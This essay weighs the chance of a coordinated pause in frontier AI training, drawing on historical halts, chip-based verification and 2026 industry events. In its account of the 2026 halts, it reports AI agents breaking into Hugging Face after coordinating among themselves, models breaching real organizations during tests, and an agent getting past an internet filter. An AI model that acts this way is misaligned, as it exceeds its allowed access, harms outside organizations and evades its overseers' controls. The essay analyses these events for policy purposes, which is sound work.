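| Reference class | Within 5 years | No time limit | Within 5 years, with forgotten failures | Range for a five-year forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls by insiders | 3 of 6 (50%) | 3 of 6 (50%) | 3 of 12 (29%) | 30% to 65% |
| Rival powers | 3 of 6 (50%) | 4 of 6 (63%) | 3 of 12 (29%) | 25% to 50% |
| Profitable products, one region | 2 of 6 (38%) | 3 of 6 (50%) | 2 of 12 (21%) | 20% to 40% |
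| Profitable products, worldwide | 0 of 5 (14%) | 2 of 5 (43%) | 0 of 10 (8%) | 8% to 14% |

The ranges reflect different ways of counting and leave out the uncertainty from having so few cases. Even if three in six is the right count, Laplace's assumptions imply a 90% probability that the true rate is between about 23% and 77%.

The estimate for worldwide halts also depends heavily on the formula, because the record contains no successes. A common alternative adds half a success and half a failure instead of one of each. This leaves the estimate for three successes in six at 50% but lowers the estimate for zero in five from 14% to 8%. We can't tell from the data which formula is better, so "roughly one in ten" is about as precise as the estimate can be for this class.

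The record is even thinner for the most valuable technologies. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of economic arguments about AI, calls the history of regulating technologies that could raise output tenfold "sparse" because few, if any, have ever existed. Of the products counted here, fossil fuels probably come closest to that scale.

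## In what ways is AI unlike these cases?

The base rates for a five-year forecast range from about 8% for worldwide halts of profitable products to about 65% for calls by insiders. AI doesn't fit cleanly into any of these groups because it is a profitable product, it has military uses, and some of the people building it are asking for limits. Some of its differences from the past cases make a pause less likely than the record suggests, and others make one more likely.

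### Money

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are committing more than $700 billion to capital spending in 2026, most of it for AI, according to McKinsey's *Frontiers of compute*. Global sales of GM seed were $2.3 billion in 1999, when the European Union stopped approving GM crops. AI developers' revenue has also grown very fast. Wing VC's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* (2026), an investor's tally that relies partly on press reports, puts OpenAI's revenue at $3.7 billion in 2024 and at a yearly rate of over $40 billion by August 2026. Anthropic's yearly rate rose from $1 billion to $65 billion in 19 months.

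The companies have also promised money that they haven't earned yet. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of the commitments run for years and probably make sense only if revenue keeps rising. German energy companies lost a lot when their reactors closed, but they had built them decades earlier.

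A pause on training would still let developers sell their existing models, much as DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs. Their losses would depend on the pause's design. By Wing VC's figures, the price of a given level of AI ability falls about tenfold a year, while the newest models stay expensive. The leading developers would soon lose their high prices if slower companies could keep training until they caught up, but not if all training stopped. Barry Eichengreen, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday warn in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that the leaders could then become "privileged monopolists." The leading developers therefore have a financial reason to prefer a strict pause to a loose one, as long as it binds their rivals too.

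### Rivalry and military value

The biologists who paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 belonged to a small field, mostly in the United States. Thorsteinson points out in a forum comment that AI researchers are far more numerous and work all over the world. But only a few companies train the most capable models, and each can slow only itself, so rivalry among them is a bigger obstacle than the number of researchers.

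The same is true of countries. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, partly because of American export controls on chips.

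Estimates differ on how long the United States could stop alone before the nearest Chinese company caught up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates around six months, and the AI Futures Project estimates about a year. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, offers an explanation for the longer figure. A follower advances partly by copying the leader, so it slows down as it gets closer and has less left to copy. In Gan's model, copying supplies about four fifths of the follower's progress at first. But Gan fitted the model to the AI Futures Project's one-year figure, so the model doesn't confirm that figure.

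The Soviet Union could stop nuclear tests on its own in the 1980s because it already had working warheads. AI developers still learn a lot from each new model, so their position is more like that of the nuclear powers in 1958, when hydrogen bombs were new.

A country that stopped AI training would give up both commercial and military advantages, which none of the past halts required. GM seed had no military value, and nuclear test explosions were not a commercial product. One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that slowing AI could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

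China also has a reason to distrust a pause that begins while it is behind. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. One study that Hatz reviews concludes that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that an AI agreement that locked in one country's lead would look equally unfair. In December 2026 Chinese researchers were resisting the American companies' calls for a slowdown and asking for targeted safeguards instead, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026).

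### Could anyone detect a secret training run?

Training an AI model produces nothing like the tremor of a nuclear test, so inspectors would have to look for the chips.

Large training runs need many chips. Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. The chips are expensive, and businesses that buy them leave sales and tax records. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, governments would use such records, along with power consumption and whistleblowers, to find the world's AI chips. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

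This kind of inspection needs the other country's consent, and the nuclear powers failed to agree on inspections in the 1950s. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, code and records of computer use. As a partial precedent, the superpowers let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites after 1987. But an inspector who reads an AI company's code might learn how to copy its models, while counting missiles teaches an inspector little about building them. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information.

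Even close monitoring misses chips that nobody has found. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that researchers could improve algorithms and train models with them in a secret data center. They could also have an existing model do some of the research. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to monitor almost every cluster to rule out such use.

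Gan argues that a pause also gets harder to police the longer it lasts. In his model, a leading country and a follower six months behind it both stop training but keep adding chips, which they use for customers and safety research. The number of chips doubles every six months, so a country that secretly resumed training would advance faster the later it did so. The follower would need 12 months to catch the leader if it cheated at the start of the pause, but less than six if it cheated after two years. The leader has to discover the cheating and respond before the follower catches up, so it must spend more on monitoring as that time shrinks.

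In Gan's main example, the pause stops being worth the cost of monitoring in month 19. Halving that cost moves that point to month 32, and doubling it means the countries never agree to pause. Gan assumed how much each country values a pause, so these dates are only illustrative. The mechanism is plausible, though, because the Soviets similarly used the 1958 nuclear test moratorium to prepare the tests that ended it.

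### Saying what has to stop

The Montreal Protocol could list the chemicals it restricted. Most proposals for an AI pause instead limit the computation used to train a model, because inspectors can check that more easily than they can judge how dangerous a model is. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times that many.

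A fixed limit on training computation gets looser as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given result halved every year, a company could train a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 within the limit after two years. After three, it could match a model that would have needed eight times the limit when the pause began.

Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some research on algorithms too, and check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also says such restrictions may become necessary, depending on how capable AI is by then. The record of restricting research is not encouraging. The flu researchers' 2012 halt didn't keep their methods secret, and the broad 2025 suspension of gain-of-function funding covered many tuberculosis projects that posed little pandemic risk.

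AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that governments could adopt a simpler rule, requiring companies to spend all their computing power on running models for customers. Inspectors would then have only one thing to check. But the rule would also stop any safety research that needs the companies' chips, and if safety research were exempt, someone would have to decide which experiments qualify.

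### No agreed condition for resuming

Biologists could end the recombinant DNA moratorium by agreeing on containment, but no comparable precaution is available for AI. Scher and colleagues want an AI halt to last until people can build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, without catastrophic risk. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement asking for a ban on building it until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely. The conditions for editing human embryos are similar, and no institution has the authority to declare those met.

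Ending an AI pause could also be dangerous, because developers could make a sudden leap if chips and algorithms had kept improving during the pause. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that the leap would be larger after a longer pause, so society might keep extending the pause to avoid it.

A vague condition for ending an AI pause would probably help it last, as it has for embryo editing, but it would also give companies a strong reason to resist the pause from the start. Few scientists in 2015 had much to lose from waiting indefinitely to edit embryos, but AI developers have investors and long contracts. A pause that ends when governments have written rules for training, as the AI Futures Project suggests, would be easier for them to accept.

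### What makes AI easier to halt

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies publicly asked for an international capacity to slow automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies and coordinating checks on what models can do. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026). There was no comparable support from within the GM crop or nuclear power industries, where companies fought the restrictions.

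These AI companies give up little by endorsing a limit before it takes effect, and they may want to shape the rules before someone else writes them. The scientists at Asilomar had that motive too and still kept their moratorium. But they had promised to stop particular experiments, while the AI executives have mostly endorsed the idea of going slower.

Governments also have more control over the supplies that AI needs than they had in most past cases. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on a single German company, Zeiss, for their mirrors. Campaigns against fossil fuels never had a single factory to target. Chip manufacturing already limits how fast companies can build data centers, according to CNAS (2026), an American think tank.

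Public opinion has also turned against fast development. In an Associated Press-NORC poll quoted in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) notes that voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 ballot measures about data centers that November, and he takes this as support for a pause on AI itself. Krueger, a University of Montreal researcher who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about AI, may be reading too much into the votes, since people also dislike data centers for their electricity use. Still, the 64% in the poll is about the same as the level of opposition to GM crops in France, 65%, when the European moratorium began.

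### Chips that cannot train

In early October 2026 more than two dozen researchers, including Krueger, Fithian and the Berkeley philosopher Holliday, published a plan for what they call a "hardwired" pause. Factories would stop making chips that can train new models and instead make inference-only chips, which can only run existing ones. These chips would restrict operations that are needed for training but not for running a model. Some might have an approved model permanently built into their circuits.

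The change would take time, so governments would first have to find and register the existing chips and check that nobody was training with them. Owners would retire the old chips as factories produced more of the new ones. The researchers envisage a pause of about ten years, during which companies could keep selling AI and scientists could use some training chips for declared research at internationally supervised sites.

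The plan would largely stop Gan's clock, because the number of chips could keep growing but the number that a cheater could use for training would not. Replacing the old chips might not take long, since Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts their useful life at one to three years. But that estimate assumes heavy use, and a country planning to cheat could make its chips last longer by storing some or using them lightly. Restarting would be slow and visible, because a country would have to convert its chip factories first.

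Simple versions of such chips already exist. Taalas, a Toronto company, sells one with a small Meta model etched into it. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, Taalas says the chip runs the model about 74 times as fast as Nvidia's H200, though nobody had published independent tests when the article appeared. The model has only eight billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. At the same density, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 125 of these chips.

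A cheaper stopgap may exist for chips already in use. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests replacing the fast cables between racks of chips with ones about 4,000 times slower. This could slow training, which needs many chips to exchange data constantly, while affecting chatbots less, because their answers are only a little text.

The plan has several weaknesses:

- **Consent:** The researchers studied only a pause that both the United States and China want, provided that each can check on the other. They don't explain how to bring about that wish. Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest part, though he says it could change quickly if AI-enabled cyberattacks got worse.
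- **Missing chips:** Krueger says that governments could locate more than 99.9% of existing chips. If there were 20 million of them, up to 20,000 could still be missing. One cheater who held them all would need about two years for a training run the size of Astra's.
- **Better algorithms:** More efficient training would shorten those two years, and approved models running on permitted chips might help researchers find the improvements. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday accept that cheating could get easier to hide, and say that the length of the pause depends partly on how fast training improves.
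- **Unfinished tools:** Fithian says that the methods for checking what existing chips are doing will need some time before they are solid.

The plan would help a lot with verifying a long pause among governments that want one. It would help much less with a pause that has to start soon, because factories would need time to switch.

### Is AI too general to stop?

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later joined Microsoft, argues in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that nobody has contained a general-purpose technology, one that people use throughout the economy, such as electricity. These technologies spread because they become cheaper and more useful. He regards nuclear weapons as a partial exception, but they are not a general-purpose technology. If AI is one, then by his account there is no precedent for containing a technology of its kind.

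Harrison replies that this is the wrong reference class, and there are good reasons to agree. Containing a technology means controlling its spread indefinitely, while a six-month pause on training requires much less. Hardly anybody tried to stop electricity, so the zero is weak evidence of how often a serious attempt would fail. Several successful halts also stopped only one activity within a broad technology. Countries gave up nuclear tests but kept their reactors, and biologists kept editing patients' cells while holding off on editing embryos for birth.

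But training better models is far more central to AI than bomb tests are to nuclear power. A pause would be more like letting factories keep their steam engines while forbidding anyone to build a stronger one. Suleyman's examples are therefore still relevant to a pause lasting many years, when every industry that expected better AI would push to resume training.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, RAND, 2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. It concludes that none is a perfect match and that the best model depends on how AI develops. If dangerous AI needs large resources and physical equipment that governments can monitor, rules like those for nuclear technology may suit it. If it is dangerous but easy to obtain, genetic engineering is the better guide. Training the most capable models currently resembles nuclear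 technology because of the chips it requires, but better algorithms would gradually make it more like genetic engineering.

Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works comparing AI with nuclear technology and concluded that the comparison is useful despite the differences, because it gives researchers concepts for describing rivalry, warns them about policies that failed, and gets people to take ambitious proposals seriously. These benefits help someone designing a pause, but they don't help much in estimating how likely one is, because the differences matter for that estimate.

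### Which differences matter most

How much each difference matters depends on how long the pause lasts. Over ten years, the greatest problems are better algorithms and the fear that a rival is secretly training models, since past halts collapsed when one side could gain a lead by cheating. Concentrated chip production is the best reason to think a pause that long could hold.

A six-month pause would be much less exposed to cheating. In Gan's main example the agreement is still worth keeping after 18 months, and even the lowest estimate of the time China would need to catch up is about six months. Verification, looser limits and the condition for resuming would matter less than whether the leading companies, or the US government, were willing to stop. The money at stake and the fear of losing to China make them reluctant, though the fear may be exaggerated for so short a pause. The strongest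 evidence that they might be willing is that some of the companies' leaders are asking for limits, which makes AI more like the recombinant DNA case than the size of the industry suggests.

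## Have AI developers ever paused, alone or together?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their own training, usually for a few weeks. Neither did so by agreement with a rival, and the industry has never paused together. The first large campaign for a joint pause came in 2023.

### The 2023 letter

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. It asked that the pause be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, and that governments impose a moratorium if the companies didn't act quickly. Companies and independent experts were supposed to use the time to write shared safety rules, with outside auditors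 checking that everyone followed them.

No developer stopped, and no government stepped in. Sam Altman said that April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. OpenAI could therefore have promised to wait with little change to its plans, but it did not. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced a new AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models then could not act coherently on their own and were barely capable of deception, so researchers had little to study. He is probably right about the experiments, but the signers of the 2023 pause letter also wanted rules and auditors, and people could have started writing rules without more powerful models. OpenAI was still complaining in November 2026 that it had to make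 major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

### Four halts in 2026

| Company and date | What stopped | Trigger | Length | Did rivals join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning on its latest models | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | No, though Anthropic made cuts of its own |
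| Anthropic, summer | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Apparently, break-ins by its models during tests | Several weeks | No, though OpenAI made cuts of its own |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | An agent that got around internet controls | No end date announced | No |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | No incident, according to the company | At least six weeks | No |

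The first halt followed an attack in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, when a large group of them broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and about 700 had joined the attack. The blogger thezvi writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that for months OpenAI had been training models that shared what amounted to a message board, and that it noticed only after the attack.

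OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it practice tasks and rewarding it for success. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28.

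At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into real organizations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A month later, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted hacking tests by outside evaluators and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

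These two halts probably overlapped, which is the closest the industry has come to a joint pause. But neither company made its halt depend on the other's, and each could resume whenever it was satisfied with its own repairs. Two companies are also too few for a coordinated pause, which would need at least three even among the five leading American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI).

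OpenAI's September halt was the broadest. On September 20 an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run. Within five days it announced that it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead reported that OpenAI acted after its agents had probed US government websites over the summer. By November 30 the company was describing the pause in the past tense and said it had come at a "real competitive cost."

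If the Press Trust of India is right about the trigger, OpenAI took five days to go from alarm to halt. The recombinant DNA, H5N1 and embryo-editing halts took 4 to 13 months because scientists first had to persuade people in other laboratories. A company's halt only needs its own managers to agree, though they will usually want to limit the damage to the business.

### Anthropic's delay

Of the four halts, only Anthropic's delay of pretraining from November to January did not follow an incident. Amodei says the company had raised its standards for alignment (making a model behave as people intend) and security, and did not yet meet them. Mathur reports that the company has moved dozens of technical employees to safety work and is moving more than 100 others. It has also built restricted computing clusters to protect its model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model.

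The delay covers one stage of one model's training. Amodei acknowledges in a note to his essay that smaller research projects continue and will make up part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). He also says Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presents all these voluntary measures as experiments, so the company has not promised to repeat them.

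A six-week delay also matters less when AI progress is speeding up. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if Anthropic lost six full weeks of progress in a year, it would still advance about 1.8 times as far as in a year at the old speed (2 × 46/52). Amodei wrote in his September essay that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. The delay adds at most about a tenth of a year.

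Outsiders also have to take the delay largely on trust, because only Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have started training.

### What the industry is asking for

The companies' employees and leaders published four major appeals in 2026. None of them asked for an immediate pause.

The first came in July, when employees asked in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) for an international capacity to slow automated AI development. The 1,386 signers, who included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, wanted the US government to support the effort. They argued that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, added in a personal comment that no individual actor was willing to stop unilaterally. OpenAI did stop unilaterally within weeks, but only briefly and after its agents had attacked another company.

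Amodei's September essay went further by calling for slower progress now. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and that the Hugging Face agents had behaved in ways that would have been catastrophic in a more capable group. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wanted outside evaluators inside the companies, common standards among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with other governments where possible. But he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress."

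Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, which exists to stop companies from restricting supply together. NDTV Profit reports that Amodei therefore wants governments to help arrange discussions between the companies and to provide limited antitrust exemptions for work on safety. The legal risk may be one reason the companies have only paused separately, since a company can stop its own training without permission but may need the government's help to make a binding agreement with its rivals.

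In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and controls on the pace of development. The last two of these would slow companies directly. A company could not use a much more capable new model to help build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, though safety work could continue. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version of this restriction. The law would also let an agency block the training or deployment of models that pass a certain level of capability without matching improvements in safety.

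The waiting period would not count as a coordinated AI pause, because companies could keep training and the initial wait would be shorter than six months. The power to block training could lead to one if the agency set a threshold that most leading developers had reached and their safeguards took at least six months to catch up. Amodei did not propose specific thresholds.

Amodei also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable." He gave three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he thinks people can build it safely. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that only the first reason disappears if China pauses too, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. Because the other two reasons would remain, a supporter of Amodei's view could oppose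 even a perfectly verified worldwide pause. Amodei does say that Anthropic would stop if it concluded it could not build AI safely, but thezvi doubts that the company would recognize such a moment.

The fourth appeal came from OpenAI a few hours later. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first test would be whether people can monitor what a model is doing. Altman and Brockman also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI."

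OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of about 10, and better models score lower. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that labs calculate it differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Perplexity can also miss improvements from reinforcement learning, which may make a model much better at a task without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI suggests using other tests alongside perplexity.

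Altman and Brockman's limits would make a developer halt only if it reached a threshold before its safeguards were ready. Amodei names who should enforce his rules, but UA.News notes that OpenAI's proposal doesn't explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

### How governments responded

President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down. In mid-September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, 2026). Two weeks later he promised never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). His opposition matters because the US government could bind most of the leading developers by itself and would have to approve any antitrust exemption.

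On September 29, the day of that promise, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to another Associated Press report, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and not enforceable in court. A few days later, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force."

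The accord came only 17 days after Amodei's first essay. Nearly all the leading American developers can evidently sign a common document quickly when it doesn't require them to slow down. They have not yet had to decide whether to sign one that does, which would be harder.

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, also met in September. Afterwards the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," with another exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue," according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The reporting channel could help the two governments trust each other, but it doesn't limit what either country trains.

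Amodei's plan is unlikely to win over the Chinese researchers who have resisted a slowdown, since he wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips and preserving the American lead. He seems to expect difficulty, because he divides international cooperation into four stages:

1. Countries ban the most dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.
2. They require safety assessments before a model's release.
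3. They limit AI's ability to improve itself.
4. They restrict the overall pace of development.

He considers the first two stages more achievable than a global slowdown. A coordinated AI pause that included China would belong to the last.

### Are the pauses self-interested?

Critics have long accused Anthropic of asking for regulation to protect itself from competitors. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said in 2025 that the company used fear to win favorable rules. In October 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. An Anthropic lobbyist then promised to revise the bill, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws.

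The November essay is hard to reconcile with a plan to shut out competitors. The proposed law would apply only to the largest developers, so smaller companies would not bear its costs. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and he opposes protecting companies from lawsuits just because they followed the law. The economist Alex Tabarrok also disputes the charge, arguing that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and in private, whereas the debate over AI is public and most people are wary of the industry.

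A law can still favor the leading companies without shutting anyone out, because slowing their rivals protects their high prices. OpenAI similarly says that a cautious company loses ground unless its rivals follow the same standards. Companies therefore have a self-interested reason to support a coordinated pause, which would make one more likely.

OpenAI and Anthropic had strong reasons of their own to pause after their models broke into other organizations, since another attack could have brought lawsuits and driven away customers. Anthropic's November delay also protects its business, because stolen model weights would help its competitors. The company went public on November 19, in the largest stock offering on record, and announced the delay eleven days later. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The news clearly didn't frighten investors, though a one-day rise doesn't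 prove that they liked the delay.

On the other hand, Anthropic moved skilled people away from making its models more capable, which is a big sacrifice when competitors are only a few months behind. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), argues that the company was therefore doing more than delaying a model. thezvi takes the middle view that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into it for reasons outsiders can't see.

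The companies' motives help predict how long they would stop. A company that pauses to repair its own systems can start again when the repairs are done, which seems to have taken weeks in the summer. In a six-month pause, most of the leading developers would have to keep waiting after finishing their own repairs, even though any of them might believe it had already dealt with the danger. None of the 2026 halts has tested whether they would.

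## What probability of a coordinated AI pause does the evidence support?

There is no joint AI pause on record, so we have to estimate the probability of one from how often something makes companies and governments seriously consider stopping, and how likely they are to stop when that happens. Both are easier to judge than the probability itself.

The pause, as defined at the outset, binds most frontier developers for at least six months and begins by the end of 2030. All the inputs are judgements, and anyone who disagrees with one can replace it and redo the calculation.

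### The formula

A serious trigger here is an event or finding that starts a wide public argument about halting the whole industry. Suppose r triggers happen in an average year, and each has a chance q of producing a coordinated pause. If n triggers happen, the chance that none produces a pause is (1 − q)ⁿ.

Nobody knows n in advance. If triggers come independently and at a steady average rate, n follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how many rare events fall in a given period. Averaging (1 − q)ⁿ over that distribution gives exp(−rqT) as the chance of no pause in T years. Writing λ for r × q, the chance of at least one pause is

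1 − exp(−λT)

If a trigger occurs every two years on average and each has a 10% chance of leading to a pause, the rate λ is 0.05 pauses a year. Over five years, the probability of a pause is 1 − exp(−λT) = 1 − exp(−0.25), or about 22%. The end of 2030 is only about four years away, so the probability of a pause by then is somewhat lower.

| Chance per trigger | Within five years | By the end of 2030 |
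|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 4% |
| 10% | 22% | 18% |
| 30% | 53% | 45% |

A rate of half a trigger a year roughly matches the record so far. Since early 2023, two events have started an argument of this kind, the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Counting every AI incident of 2026 would give several triggers a year, but most of those led to nothing outside the company concerned, so the chance per trigger would have to be lower. The probability of a pause depends only on the number of triggers a year multiplied by the chance per trigger.

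Neither event led to a coordinated pause, but that is only weak evidence about the chance that a single trigger leads to one. If that chance were 30%, two triggers would both fail to lead to a pause about half the time.

### What past halts imply

The base rates for earlier technologies are chances that a whole dispute ends in a halt within five years. They can't go straight into the formula, because several triggers may fall within five years. If 2.5 triggers together give a 20% chance, each contributes −ln(0.8) / 2.5, or about 9%. Converting all the ranges in this way gives these chances per trigger:

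- 3% to 6% for worldwide halts of profitable products
- 9% to 20% for halts of profitable products in one region
- 12% to 28% for halts among rival powers
- 14% to 42% for calls by insiders

The conversion assumes that past disputes also had a trigger every two years, which is only roughly true.

A 2% chance is below all of these. It makes sense only if the money at stake and the rivalry with China weigh more heavily than comparable pressures did in any past case. A 10% chance makes sense if AI is like GM crops in Europe, or like the less successful proposals among the nuclear powers. To justify 30%, a forecaster would need to believe both that the companies' leaders would accept real limits, as the biologists did in 1974, and that the small number of developers and chip factories makes a halt easy to enforce.

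### A pause in the United States

A US law alone could bind most of the leading developers, so the closest precedent is a halt of a profitable product in one region, which has a probability of 9% to 20% per trigger.

Rivalry with China pushes the probability of an AI pause below that range, because a six-month pause could use up most of the American lead. President Trump also opposes slowing down, though his term ends in January 2029, nearly two years before the deadline.

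Support inside the industry is evidence in the other direction. According to UA.News, Amodei thinks only a law would get most companies to comply. In *AI #196*, thezvi noted that senators were calling for action on AI in late November 2026, although OpenAI and Google had both just released new models. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, is more hopeful about regulation within one country than between countries, since a national government already has the power to enforce it. He is still fairly pessimistic overall.

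A reasonable middle estimate is an 8% chance of a coordinated pause per trigger, just below the range for regional halts, with a low of 2% and a high of 20%. These are averages over the whole period. For example, one trigger under Trump with a 3% chance and another under his successor with a 13% chance would give about the same overall probability as two triggers at 8%.

### A pause that includes China

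Carlsmith thinks the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each player's best move is to do what the other does. People often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Carlsmith's example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does and 10% if neither rushes.

Suppose that a government values a future led by its own country at 1, one led by its rival at 0.5, a shared future at 0.75 and extinction at 0. I added these values to his example to show how it works.

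| | The rival races | The rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Race (and win) | 50% × 1 = 0.50 | 50% × 1 = 0.50 |
| Hold back | 40% × 0.5 = 0.20 | 90% × 0.75 = 0.68 |

The government should race if its rival races and hold back if its rival holds back, so a credible promise from one country can change what is best for the other.

This works only if both governments think the danger is large. If mutual restraint cuts the risk by four fifths, as in Carlsmith's example, a government with these values should hold back only if it thinks the risk from racing is above about 29%. If it minded a rival-led future much less and valued it at 0.9, the threshold would fall to about 6%. Carlsmith points out that a government that doesn't believe in the risk will race regardless. A trigger could matter mostly by changing that belief.

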